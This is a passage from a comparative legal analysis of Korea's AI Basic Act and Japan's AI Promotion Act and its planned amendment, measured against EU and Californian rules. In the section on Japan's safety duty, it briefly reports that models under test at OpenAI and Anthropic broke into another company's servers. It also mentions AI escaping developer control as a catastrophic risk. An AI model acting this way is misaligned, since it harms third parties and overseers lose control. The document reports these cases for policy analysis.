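The Act has already been amended twice. Both amendments add to its promotional half, and neither changes any of these points. The first, in force since 21 July 2026, directs public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, and provides support for people who have difficulty using AI (Edaily, *AI기본법 시행 반년*, 2026). It came with a scheme for officially confirming that a product counts as AI for public purchasing, which Lee Gwang-wook warns companies not to confuse with the confirmation of high-impact status. The second, passed in October, requires data sets built with government money to be available through a national platform called AI Hub, and creates a single place to find out where public and private data are held (Newspim, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과*, 2026).

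The duties on companies are the subject of bills that members have introduced since June, several of which 안 lists. Besides the bill on high-risk models, they include:

| Sponsor | Proposal | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party | Exempt routine editing from labels; lighter marks for cultural products | Fewer duties |
| Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party | Split labelling between developers and deployers | Same duties, clearer division |
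| Lee Hoon-ki, Democratic Party | State that developers may train AI on non-personal data | More freedom |
| Chae Hyun-il, Democratic Party | Security reviews and access controls for AI in public bodies | Falls mainly on the state |
| Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party | Treat AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact | More duties |

Jeon's bill would resolve one of Kang's questions, about personnel decisions after hiring. It would also bring Korea's list closer to Europe's, which already covers task allocation and worker monitoring.

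On 29 October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, announced that it had sent 19 requests to MSIT. It wants the ministry to finish the two overdue notices and to clarify which AI tools for drug research fall outside the high-impact rules. It also wants a narrower definition of generative AI. The current one covers systems that imitate the structure and characteristics of their input data, so it might include software that only produces a score or a probability, such as a bank's scoring model. That software could then need the same labels as an image generator.

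The federation first asks MSIT to count companies' in-house use of AI as internal use, even when they share the AI with legally separate affiliates, but only if the AI is not high-impact. So the federation is not asking for the bank's loophole, and the government could close that loophole without conflicting with this request.

The federation also wants to end the requirement that high-impact businesses publish what they have done to comply, for example on their websites. It calls this unhelpful because much of the information is a trade secret, and proposes that developers instead give their risk plans and explanations to the companies that deploy their systems. Requiring developers to do so would be a real improvement, because they currently only have a duty to make an effort to supply such material, so a hospital or recruiter that depends on it may not get it. But the federation does not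 mention that ending publication would leave researchers and reporters with very little to check, because Korea has no public register of high-impact systems.

The federation also asks that a business that turns an ordinary office AI into a high-impact one take over responsibility for the risks. The EU Act already has a similar rule. Like the two labelling bills, this request would move Korean law closer to the European text, with the stated aim of making the law easier for business. Two years after lawmakers merged roles that European law separates, companies are among those asking to separate them, which fits the cycle Halliday and Carruthers describe.

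### Clarify first, add later

The presidential AI committee's 6 November decision to amend existing laws before writing new ones was part of a framework for all future AI legislation. For business regulation, the framework calls for clarifying existing duties before adding new ones, 김 reports. However, if misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, physical safety or fundamental rights that existing law cannot deal with, the government is to legislate quickly.

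The committee was reacting to the growing number of AI bills. Members of the current Assembly introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. The framework guides ministries, and the committee will check whether they follow it, but legislators can still introduce any bill they like. Its exception for actual danger resembles the one in the grace period. In both cases the state reserves its strongest response for harm that is already visible, and Korea's large privacy fines also came about in response to such harm.

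MSIT's own plan fits the framework. A study group the ministry set up in March has met 49 times, and the ministry intends to present the result at a public hearing in December. The main change is to whom the Act regulates, so the plan could settle both the bank's case and how labelling duties are divided. For AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, MSIT will begin with safety guidelines because it thinks the debate is not yet developed enough for a statute.

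The broadcasting and communications regulator is preparing a separate law to protect users of AI that is not high-impact, which may give companies a second authority to answer to. Korea's strict privacy law could also make it harder to gather evidence under the AI Basic Act. Better records of what an AI system did are widely seen as necessary after an accident, but they can contain personal data about people who have no contract with the company. Park Ji-yeon argues that consent often cannot make such records lawful and that they need a legal basis of their own.

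### Toothless or just early?

Kyoungsic Min, the privacy lawyer who had doubted that the Act would do much at first, became more critical after seeing the draft decree in 2025. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min called the Act's regulatory functions "largely symbolic". Min argued that the government was delaying the consequences through a grace period, whose effect the ministry's documents compared to a regulatory moratorium. It was also keeping the number of regulated companies small, for example by adding no fields to the statutory list of high-impact uses. Min concluded that real oversight of AI would have to come from the privacy statute, PIPA.

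Events since then partly support Min. The notices are late, the fines are still suspended, and the privacy regulator imposed the year's heavy penalties, though for data leaks and tracking rather than AI. Min also feared a grace period of several years, and it is too early to say whether that will happen.

Defenders of guidance point to the kind of law this is. Kim Jong-il, who heads Hwawoo's games practice, describes the AI Basic Act as administrative regulation meant to ensure safety and the user's right to know, in contrast to Korea's rules on paid random items in games, which the authorities police. A defender of guidance can add that punishing companies now would be unfair when lawyers who specialise in the Act can't say whether a bank is covered. Some companies are also going beyond what the Act requires, and Kang reports that firms are considering a "medium-risk" category for services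 that are not high-impact but could still hurt consumers.

These arguments justify a delay for the unclear duties better than for the clear ones. A company doesn't need guidance to know whether its chatbot tells users that it is a chatbot. Guidance also works best when companies believe that enforcement will follow. A delay of "at least one year" lets them wait and see because, unlike a fixed one-year delay, it sets no deadline. In Japan, well-known companies often follow the privacy regulator's guidance without being fined, but they had bad publicity to fear, and MSIT has not so far made much use of publicity against companies that ignore the Act.

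Most of the evidence from the first year concerns demand for advice. Korean press reports on the Act from July to mid-November describe consultations, guidelines, seminars and bills, and mention no investigation or corrective order under it. This is expected during the grace period, but there may still have been unreported investigations or orders, since an inquiry can stay confidential and the exception for serious harm has been available throughout.

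Compliance with the labelling rules would be fairly easy to measure. The ministry could open the hundred most popular AI services in Korea, count how many give the notice, and check a file downloaded from each for the mark. This would not require investigative powers or the companies' cooperation. Counting once before the grace period ends and again a year later would show whether guidance had worked. The high-impact duties are harder to check from outside because companies hold the risk plans and the records of human oversight.

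## Why did Japan's 2025 AI law copy so little from Europe?

Japan's AI Promotion Act contains no fines, unlike Korea's law, whose fines have been postponed. The Japanese government knew the European text well when it wrote the bill, and as late as May 2024 its officials were considering binding duties for developers of the largest models. A year later the Diet passed a law that consists mostly of instructions to the government.

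### A law addressed to the state

Japan's Act has 28 articles, while the EU Act has 113 articles and 180 recitals, according to the law firm CMS's comparison, *Japan AI Act and EU AI Act, same name but false siblings?* (2025). Most of the Japanese articles set tasks for the state, such as funding research, sharing computing facilities and training specialists. The principles in Article 3 include keeping the ability to develop AI in Japan, making its industry more competitive and leading the writing of international rules. They also include transparency, as a safeguard against misuse.

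Article 7 applies to any business that develops AI, offers it or uses it in its work. According to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, such a business must make reasonable efforts to become more efficient by using AI, and must comply with the policies that national and local governments adopt under the Act. Future of Privacy Forum interprets the second duty as requiring only efforts as well. The official translation uses the words "must cooperate", which supports White & Case's reading, but the difference matters little because the Act doesn't penalise a breach of either duty. The first duty may surprise European readers more, since it legally requires businesses to try to use more AI.

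Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to supervision. If a recruitment tool marked women down, officials could analyse the case, ask the maker how the tool works and advise a change, but they could not compel an answer or order the tool off the market. Any penalty would have to come from other statutes, such as employment law. The government planned to study deepfake pornography and gender discrimination in AI-assisted hiring, according to Bird & Bird's *Japan's New AI Act*.

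The AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the Prime Minister and the whole cabinet, first met on 12 September 2025. It issued its guidelines under Article 13 on 19 December, and the cabinet approved the first Basic Plan four days later. The draft AI budget for fiscal 2026 was 502.7 billion yen. White & Case report that 455.9 billion of this was for strengthening Japan's ability to develop AI, including 387.3 billion for a model meant for robots and other machines. AI governance got 1.1 billion, about 0.2% of the total. Guidelines cost little to write, so the small share doesn't prove neglect, but 1.1 billion yen would not pay for many inspectors.

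### How binding duties dropped out

In February 2024 three members of a ruling-party working group, the lawyers Tonomura and Okada and the law professor Ikegai, presented a draft on legal governance with two colleagues. *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024) observed that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards legal regulation of frontier models. The party's white paper that April, *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), called for soft law (guidelines and other rules without legal force) plus the minimum necessary hard law (binding statutes). Its subtitle gave the aim of making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country.

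The government's AI Strategy Team went into more detail in May, in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024). The team had begun its study partly because critics doubted that self-regulation would reduce the risks enough. It noted that Europe and the United States had different aims but both put legal duties on developers of very large general-purpose models. For Japan it sketched "co-regulation", in which a statute would set basic duties to manage risk and disclose information, and a specialist body such as Japan's AI Safety Institute would write the details together with companies. The EU has a similar arrangement in Article 55 and the Code of Practice. The team presented co-regulation as an option to study, not as a proposal.

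A study group under the government's AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts, then took over and heard from 15 researchers, companies and other organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. On 26 December 2024 the council endorsed a draft report under which the state would regulate only where it could not expect companies to act voluntarily, as Jiji Press reported that day. According to Bird & Bird, policymakers had at first considered following Europe, but businesses and government leaders who feared this would harm innovation dissuaded them.

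The council endorsed its draft more than three weeks before President Trump revoked Biden's order, so the American retreat from regulation doesn't explain Japan's choice well. Trump had already won the election by then, so Japanese officials may have expected the revocation.

### The council's reasons

The council published its final version in February 2025 as *中間とりまとめ* (2025), an interim report that summarises the EU Act on its second page, including the four tiers of risk and the 10^25 threshold. The report's main argument against a similar law is that Japan already has laws for most of the harms. It pairs each risk with statutes, such as vehicle safety and product liability law for a malfunctioning self-driving car, and labour and anti-discrimination law for biased hiring software. Japanese prosecutors had already used ordinary criminal law against people who made face-swapped pornography,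 wrote a computer virus with generative AI, or used an AI-generated woman to commit fraud.

Japan's existing rules are a fairly good substitute for the EU's rules on high-risk uses. For example, the Strategy Team's 2024 paper notes that credit card companies may use AI to estimate what a customer can repay, but not by methods likely to cause unfair discrimination. A Japanese credit applicant therefore has some protection in a field that both the EU and Korea list as sensitive, though without the documentation, registration and human oversight that the EU Act will require.

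The argument is much weaker for frontier models. In the council's table, the entry for humans losing control of a very capable general AI is "none". For weapons development and cyberattacks with AI, the council asked the relevant ministries to consider further measures. Sector laws also apply mostly when someone uses a system, so they leave a gap during training and testing. A member of the working group now reviewing the Act pointed this out in October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞.

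The council also feared that Japan was falling behind. It cited government figures on who uses generative AI:

| | Japan | US | China | Germany | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 9.1% | 46.3% | 56.3% | 34.6% | 39.8% |
| Companies, for work | 46.8% | 84.7% | 84.4% | 72.7% | not given |

Private investment in AI was low, and the Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford ranking that put Japan twelfth. 鶴岡 (2025), an economy ministry official, argues in *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* that full dependence on foreign AI could widen Japan's deficit in digital services, which reached 6.7 trillion yen in 2024.

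These figures explain the politics better than they support the conclusion. Japan fell behind without any AI statute, so strict rules cannot have caused the lag, though adopting them might have made it worse. The council's own surveys suggest that some people wanted more rules before they would use AI. Among 620 people who were undecided about generative AI or unwilling to use it, 22% said proper monitoring and auditing would make them want to use it. In another survey covering 17 countries, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed, and 77% wanted regulation.

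The council's third reason was that Japanese companies are generally regarded as highly law-abiding, so a new regulation might make them hesitate more than necessary to develop or launch products. It cited no evidence for this. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the council's trust in guidelines. If companies follow guidelines as carefully as statutes, guidelines should make them hesitate too, and if they follow them less carefully, guidelines protect people less. The council could answer that guidelines leave companies free to choose their methods and that officials can correct a bad guideline quickly. Those are real advantages, but they depend on how the guidelines work.

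Its argument about compute thresholds was stronger. It wrote that developers had begun to build very capable models without enormous scale, so Japan should consider which criteria to use. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below Korea's threshold, which supports this point.

### Rules that Japan wrote itself

The main guidelines are the AI Guidelines for Business, which the economy and communications ministries first published in April 2024. They set out ten principles for everyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education, fair competition and innovation. The ministries call the approach goal-based, because it states an aim and leaves the method to the company. A company that screens video interviews with AI, for example, has to work out what fairness requires. The Strategy Team described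 one employer that has a person recheck every candidate the software rejects.

Bird & Bird considers the guidelines comparable to the EU's risk-based approach because they call for more care where the risk is greater. But the guidelines don't list high-risk uses, so two companies with the same product can reach different conclusions about its risk without either being wrong.

Soft law is quick to change partly because outsiders get less time to object. The ministries treat the guidelines as a living document and have updated them several times. Since August 2026 a working group has been revising the part on risks. It had met three times by late October, and the secretariat has not published its papers for any of the meetings, as 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026) reports. 新経済連盟, an association of technology companies, objected in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that the government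 had given the public less than a week to comment on a new draft of the Basic Plan, and it had made a similar complaint about the Article 13 guidelines. The council's interim report, by contrast, was open for consultation for four weeks and drew 4,557 comments, according to the secretariat's summary.

For advanced models, the Article 13 guidelines follow the Hiroshima AI Process, as the council wanted. Japan launched the process as chair of the G7 in 2023, and it produced guiding principles for everyone involved in AI and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. G7 leaders approved both that December, and by May 2024 a "Friends Group" of 49 countries and regions supported them. Under these texts, developers should identify and reduce risks before and after release and respond to incidents. Article 55 of the EU Act requires much the same, but no regulator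 enforces the Hiroshima texts. Japan put forward a model whose drafting it had led instead of adopting the European one.

The code also has a reporting framework, which the G7 worked on under Italy's presidency in 2024 and the OECD launched in February 2025. Companies answer a questionnaire about their own practices, such as how they test for risks and secure their models, and the OECD publishes the answers. Thirteen companies pledged at the launch to take part, six of them American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank). Meta and xAI were not among them, and companies face no penalty for staying out.

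### Do companies follow guidance?

More than half of the Hiroshima pledges came from Japan, which is some of the better evidence that Japanese companies cooperate without compulsion. Japan's privacy regulator has also found that well-known companies usually follow its guidance. But filling in a questionnaire takes little effort and brings good publicity, so it is weak evidence that a company would delay a profitable product because a guideline advised it to.

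In a 2023 survey that the council cited, more Japanese than American companies worried about unreliable or opaque AI, but fewer were taking steps to manage the risks. The survey predates the AI Guidelines for Business, so it isn't evidence that those guidelines failed. But Japanese ministries had been issuing non-binding AI guidelines since 2016, and these had evidently not put Japanese companies ahead of American ones in managing AI risks.

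The most direct test so far came from Article 16. On 18 November 2026, the working group reviewing the Act circulated an outline of its conclusions, in which it wrote that some businesses had not cooperated with government inquiries made under that article. 日本時事新聞 notes that the outline does not identify the businesses or the inquiries. The outline also gives no numbers, which makes the finding hard to assess. If officials had questioned forty companies and two had ignored them, for example, the 95% response rate would be excellent for a voluntary scheme. But if those two had built the most capable models on the Japanese market, the government would have failed to learn what it most needed to know.

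There is fairly little reason to suspect the working group of exaggerating, although its members were about to recommend new powers. Four of the seven members, including a representative of the business federation Keidanren, had sat on the panels behind the 2025 Act, and the outline stresses that Japan should not change its basic policy of promoting AI. Minutes of the first meeting record a milder version of the same view, that voluntary information-gathering works in some places and not in others. Another comment was that the government may now need hard law for some kinds of disclosure.

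Members also found problems with Article 16. It applies when somebody has already infringed people's rights, so it is unclear whether officials can use it to ask about a harm that has not yet happened. A company that refuses to answer risks little, even if it arguably breaks its duty to cooperate under Article 7.

Soft law is thought to work in Japan mostly because Japanese companies have long relationships with their ministries and expect to need their goodwill. But most of the generative AI used in Japan comes from abroad, as the council wrote in 2025. A developer in California may care about its reputation in Japan, but it has less reason to fear a ministry's displeasure. The council recognized this problem and recommended considering rules that would expressly cover foreign businesses. White & Case point out that the Act does not clearly define its territorial scope. The later guidelines,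 not the Act, named overseas companies.

Not all foreign developers want AI governance to stay voluntary. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the working group that companies' own efforts were "insufficient" and supported clear rules for frontier developers, with government oversight. It also asked that reports to the Hiroshima process count towards any legal reporting duty. At the same hearing, Google warned against rigid rules and opposed duties that apply before a company releases a model. Anthropic's support is weaker evidence of a general change of mind than it may seem, because a company that already reports to regulators in Europe and California has less to lose from a Japanese rule.

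Japan's preference for soft law was always conditional. The council had reserved legislation for cases where voluntary effort could not be relied on, and a supplementary article of the Act requires the government to review how the law is working and take any necessary steps. A refused inquiry is close to such a case. The working group's answer is a narrow set of duties, with penalties for companies that ignore the state. Even some advocates of deregulation have shifted. *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (2026), submitted in June by seven members of the government's Regulatory Reform Council, argues that reform should include stronger enforcement and, where the risk warrants them, new or stricter rules.

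### What the name "AI Act" hides

Japanese officials and journalists call the statute the *AI-hō*, or "AI Act", the same short name as the European regulation. CMS finds some real similarities, since both laws define AI broadly, cover a wide range of people, set out comparable principles and have a central authority. But the authorities are only superficially alike, because the Japanese headquarters is the cabinet under another name and has none of the European AI Office's powers to compel companies.

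The Act's headquarters is much more likely to have a domestic origin than to come from "the same European idea" of a one-stop authority, as CMS suggest. Japan's Basic Act on Intellectual Property of 2002 had already created a headquarters under the Prime Minister that draws up a national plan, and later Japanese statutes reused the design. Future of Privacy Forum also observe that the Act does not adopt the OECD's definition of AI, which the EU followed. Japan did borrow one institution around this time, its AI Safety Institute of February 2024, but from British and American models.

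The EU AI Act clearly influenced the debate in Japan, but no European rule entered the Japanese Act, so this was not a legal transplant. Officials described the EU Act in each of their main papers, compared their own ideas with it and adopted the term "risk-based". If "transplant" also covered deliberate decisions not to copy a law, every government that read the EU Act would count as a recipient, and no evidence could count against the Brussels effect. Readers can find the EU's influence only in the preparatory papers, because the statute itself shows almost no trace of it.

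Japan's clearest borrowing from Europe in 2025 was outside the AI Promotion Act, in a draft Principle Code for generative AI that the government's intellectual property headquarters published in December. Under the draft, companies would publish an overview of the kinds of data they trained on, much like the public summary that the EU AI Act requires. The Japanese code is voluntary and works by "comply or explain", meaning that a company either follows each principle or publishes its reasons for not doing so. This method became well known through British codes for listed companies, and Japan had already adopted it for investors. In comments of January 2026, the Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟) noted the draft's references to the EU Act and to the investor code, and asked which article of the AI Promotion Act it rested on. White & Case found no connection to any specific article.

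## What would Japan's planned amendment require, and what is borrowed?

Eighteen months after the Diet passed an AI law with no penalties, a Japanese government panel outlined a bill that would add them. The bill would apply only to providers of highly capable AI and cover only a few severe dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. The EU and California already regulate much the same companies, and the panel compared both laws before settling on its plan. But companies would avoid punishment if they complied with the government in time, an approach common in Japanese administrative law.

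### From the first meeting to the bill

Officials had been moving in this direction for months. Between February and the end of March 2026 they held three meetings on strengthening Japan's AI Safety Institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026). In June the government published a draft revision of its AI Basic Plan that stressed cyberattacks using AI. The government had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The cabinet adopted the revised plan on 14 July with a promise to keep the AI Promotion Act under "proactive and constant" review, according to One Asia Lawyers Group's newsletter on Japanese AI law (2026).

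The Cabinet Office working group that drafted the amendment first met on 28 October. Its chair is Shishido Jōji, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, and its other six members include an AI researcher and the head of the AI company ABEJA. Shiozaki Akihisa, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told them that arguing whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough.

日本時事新聞 summarises the minutes, which record opinions without names. Members worried that companies unable to tell whether the law covered them would hold back, and that a law the state could not enforce abroad would burden only Japanese companies. One suggestion was to consider emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake.

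On 11 November the group's secretariat proposed a way to keep the law narrow. It divided AI systems into those above and below some level of performance, and risks into a few specified ones and others. It saw a strong need for new legislation only where a high-performing system poses a specified risk. Existing statutes and guidelines would cover the other cases. It also proposed regulating AI service providers before users, since criminal law and industry statutes already cover most users.

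A week later the group agreed on a fuller outline by circulating papers instead of meeting. On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel presented the outline of the bill itself.

The government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet, according to Jiji's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, but it has not announced a date. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, an article on a Pakistani technology site, expects it in the ordinary session of 2027. That session normally opens in January and lasts 150 days, so the Diet could pass the bill by about June. Ministries would then need time to write the detailed criteria. The 2025 Act took three months from passage to full effect, while the privacy surcharge that the Diet passed in July 2026 may take two years. The new duties will probably not take effect before the second half of 2027.

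The government still aims to promote AI. In early December it was planning to review more than 16,000 laws and other rules to allow wider use of AI, according to *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026). In its outline of 18 November, the working group had also called it inappropriate to regulate the development or use of AI as such.

### The five items

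The group listed five things for the law to contain: a safety duty, reports to the state, recommendations and orders, penalties, and a larger role for the AI Safety Institute.

The safety duty requires providers to take measures against the risks of their AI. A Kyodo report on the bill, relayed in IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), gives the best indication of what this means in practice. Companies would have to make their systems refuse questions about topics such as how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They would also have to stop an AI from doing things nobody intended, such as breaking into another company's servers. Models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had done roughly that earlier in the year.

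A provider would have to report when its AI has caused serious harm, and the state could also demand information. The group thought officials must be able to gather facts quickly when serious harm has occurred or is threatened. Article 16 of the 2025 Act does not give them this power, and the group cited some companies' refusal to answer as one reason for legislation.

If a provider's safety measures look inadequate, the government may recommend changes and later order them. The penalties enforce the orders and the reporting duties.

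The AI Safety Institute already evaluates models, and the group wanted to expand its role but had not yet defined the new one. Faisal reports that the institute would assess how capable a system is and whether its safeguards are good enough. A ministry that lacks its own AI specialists would struggle to apply the rest of the law without this help.

### How the indirect penalty works

The group rejected direct penalties for anything a company does or fails to do in developing or using AI, and chose an "indirect" penalty for ignoring the state. For example, if a chatbot popular in Japan told a criminal how to break into a hospital's network and the criminal used the advice, the company behind the chatbot could be penalized for ignoring the state, but not for the advice itself.

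1. The provider may already be in breach of its safety duty, because its safeguards let the answer through. It faces no penalty for that.
2. Officials learn of the attack and demand information. If the provider refuses, it can be punished.
3. Officials judge the safeguards inadequate and recommend improvements. The provider may ignore them for the moment.
4. The government orders the improvements.
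5. The provider disobeys the order and faces a penalty.

A provider that answers the questions and repairs its chatbot at the third or fourth step pays nothing, whatever happened to the hospital.

The published accounts leave some doubt about whether a company could be punished for ignoring a recommendation or only for disobeying an order. The group's list of contents on 18 November attached penalties to breaches of the reporting duty and to disobeying orders. Its explanation, however, referred to companies that ignore a demand for a report or a recommendation, according to 日本時事新聞. In Kyodo's account of the later bill, the penalty comes after an order, which is the usual sequence in Japan.

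A more important difference between the two passages is when a provider can be punished for concealing a serious accident. Under the first wording, concealment breaks the provider's reporting duty and can be punished at once, but under the second, the provider can be punished only after it refuses to answer officials' questions. Officials can't ask about an accident they have never heard of, so the second wording would protect the companies that are best at hiding accidents.

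Faisal gives the maximum penalties as 100 million yen (about $628,000) for a company that disobeys an order and a year in prison for an individual. These figures remain unconfirmed. On 18 November, the working group left open both the type of penalty and the maximum, and neither Jiji's report on the bill nor Kyodo's gives an amount.

The figures are still plausible, because they are close to standard Japanese penalties. Under the privacy law, the APPI, a company that disobeys the regulator's order can be fined up to 100 million yen, and the person responsible can go to prison for up to a year. Japan's law on large online platforms, in force since April 2025, sets the same maximum penalties, so a drafter who wanted uncontroversial figures would probably choose them.

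With fines at that level, a provider can profit from delay. If adequate safeguards cost $10 million a year and officials need nine months to get from the first complaint to an order, a provider that waits for the order saves $7.5 million and pays no fine. If it then disobeys the order, the maximum fine equals about 23 days' spending on safeguards.

There is still a good argument for the indirect method, because nobody has settled how often a chatbot may fail to refuse a dangerous question before its safeguards count as inadequate. A direct penalty would punish companies for guessing wrong, while under an order they would learn what to change and have a chance to do it. The method also suits the group's original problem, which was companies that would not answer.

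It works much less well for a sudden catastrophe, because an order issued after a successful biological attack comes too late to help the victims. Under the APPI, the privacy regulator can issue an emergency order without a prior recommendation, and the AI bill could copy that power. Emergency orders came up at the group's first meeting, but Kyodo's summary of the bill does not mention them.

### Who is covered

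The law would apply to AI that is used in Japan and is able to play a central part in causing serious harm through cyberattacks, through terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials or explosives, or through behaviour its provider did not expect. The group was considering an exemption for specialised services that carry little risk by design, which might cover a tool that can only translate.

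The service must also have a certain amount of use in Japan, though the group gave no number of users. It wrote that foreign providers who meet this test should "naturally" be covered. Kyodo reports that the detailed criteria will come later and that people who only use AI face no penalties.

The outline of 18 November contains no compute threshold, although the group's papers compared the EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP with the 10^26 used in California and other American states. At the first meeting, one participant pointed out that the compute needed for a given level of capability will fall, so the law would also need a way to measure capability. This was sound advice. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has written that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so a Japanese law that copied the Californian threshold would miss them.

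Testing capability creates uncertainty, because a company can count its own chips but can't be sure how officials will rate its model. Faisal reports that the government would designate "specified service providers" by the size of their user base and the performance of their products. A designated company would at least know that it had duties. Under the platform law, the communications ministry also designates platforms by size, including Google and Meta.

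The group thought the upstream company should take the safety measures, and warned against putting identical duties on businesses that merely build into their own products an AI whose safety the law already ensures. This leaves a gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a Japanese start-up offers a chatbot built on such a model and the foreign developer provides no service in Japan, no upstream company would have the duty. The start-up might then have to bear it alone, though it may know little about how the model was trained. In October the group noted the issue of open-weight models whose developer is unknown, but reported no solution.

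Models that are not yet on sale are even harder to cover. A developer testing a new model in California provides no service in Japan, so a law about service providers may not apply. Yet the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during tests. If the models had attacked a company in Osaka, the legal outcome might have depended on whether earlier versions were already on the Japanese market. The EU faces a similar difficulty, but its Act requires providers to assess risks that arise from development. In mid-November the Japanese secretariat had not yet decided how to treat research and development as opposed to the sale of services.

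### What California requires

Governor Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025 to replace a more demanding bill he had vetoed a year before. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

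Such a developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects its model weights. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also come about in one of a few ways, such as the model helping with a chemical or biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

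The developer publishes a report with each new frontier model and sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

Under this law, California cannot prescribe tests or order a model off the market. Its attorney general can sue without any official first issuing a recommendation or an order, and a court can impose up to $1 million for each violation. If a large developer promises in its framework to test whether every model could help with biological weapons, it breaks the law as soon as it skips a test.

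### Which model does the Japanese draft follow?

| | Japan's outline | EU rules for systemic-risk models | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Capability and use in Japan, with no figures yet | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Dangers | Cyberattacks, certain kinds of terrorism, unexpected behaviour | Systemic risks in general; the Code names four | Catastrophic risks, defined by deaths, injuries or damage |
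| Main duty | Take safety measures and report serious harm | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the weights | Publish a safety framework, follow it, report incidents |
| Public information | No duty reported | Limited | Frameworks and a report on each new model |
| Orders to change conduct | Yes | Yes, up to withdrawal of the model | No |
| First thing punished | Disobeying an order or failing to report | The breach itself, if intentional or negligent | The breach itself |
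| Maximum penalty | 100 million yen reported, unconfirmed | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |

The Japanese draft gives the state powers closer to those in EU law than to those in California's. Japanese officials could demand information, judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough and order better ones, as the Commission can. California lets companies write their own rules and relies on publication, which the Japanese outline does not seem to require. Researchers in Japan would therefore learn little about a provider's safeguards from the Japanese law, though they could read the framework that the same company publishes for California.

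The planned amendment covers a range of dangers closer to California's than to the EU's. It leaves out harmful manipulation, which signatories of the European Code must examine, and has nothing like the EU's duties on training data or copyright for general-purpose models. It also makes local use part of the trigger, which neither of the other laws does.

None of this proves copying. Korea's labelling rule shares an unusual phrase with the European text, but the short Japanese outline contains no comparable evidence. The group cited the EU and Californian laws to show that other places already impose duties on developers, and it wanted the Japanese rules to fit with them so that global companies would not face conflicting demands. That is clearer evidence of influence on the decision to legislate than on the content of the law.

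The idea of a binding duty on frontier developers also has a history in Japan. Three members of the working group had signed the February 2024 draft on the subject. The November 2026 outline looks much like the co-regulation that the government's AI Strategy Team sketched in May 2024, but it is narrower and adds orders.

The sequence of recommendation, order and penalty is the most Japanese part of the amendment. The APPI has had it in some form since 2003, and lawmakers used it again for large platforms. Otto Kahn-Freund's example of the British rule on unfair dismissal is a fairly close parallel, because Parliament adopted a foreign duty without the strong remedy. Japan's planned duty likewise resembles duties in foreign law, while its remedy is the one that Japanese lawyers are used to.

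The bill's text will be better evidence of borrowing than its outline. The case for a transplant will be much stronger if the bill's definition of a serious incident follows the list in California's act, or if its safety duty repeats the EU's words about assessing and reducing systemic risks.

### What the companies asked for

On 11 November the group heard from three Japanese companies (NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions) and three American ones (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI). The Cabinet Office has not published the papers from OpenAI and Sakana AI. The requests below came from Anthropic, Google and SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops Japanese language models.

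| Company | Request | The outline of 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Binding rules only for frontier developers, with government oversight | Largely met |
| Anthropic | Mandatory reports of serious incidents | Met |
| Anthropic | Mandatory risk reports every six months | Not included |
| Anthropic | One evaluation and one report that every country accepts | Only a general aim of fitting in with foreign rules |
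| Google | No duties that apply before release | Undecided |
| Google | Incident reports only for cases such as serious harm that has actually occurred in Japan | Partly met, but the state may also ask about harm that threatens |
| Google | The same safety standards whatever a company's size or nationality, and for open-weight models too | Partly met: foreign providers are covered, but only above a certain level of use |
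| SB Intuitions | Reports limited to what is necessary, with care for trade secrets | Met in principle |
| SB Intuitions | Rules that work equally well on foreign providers and servers | Met on paper |

Such a table probably overstates the companies' influence. Members called for effective enforcement abroad on 28 October, two weeks before SB Intuitions did. The secretariat had also written its own four-part draft, with a safety duty, reports, recommendations and orders, before the hearing began.

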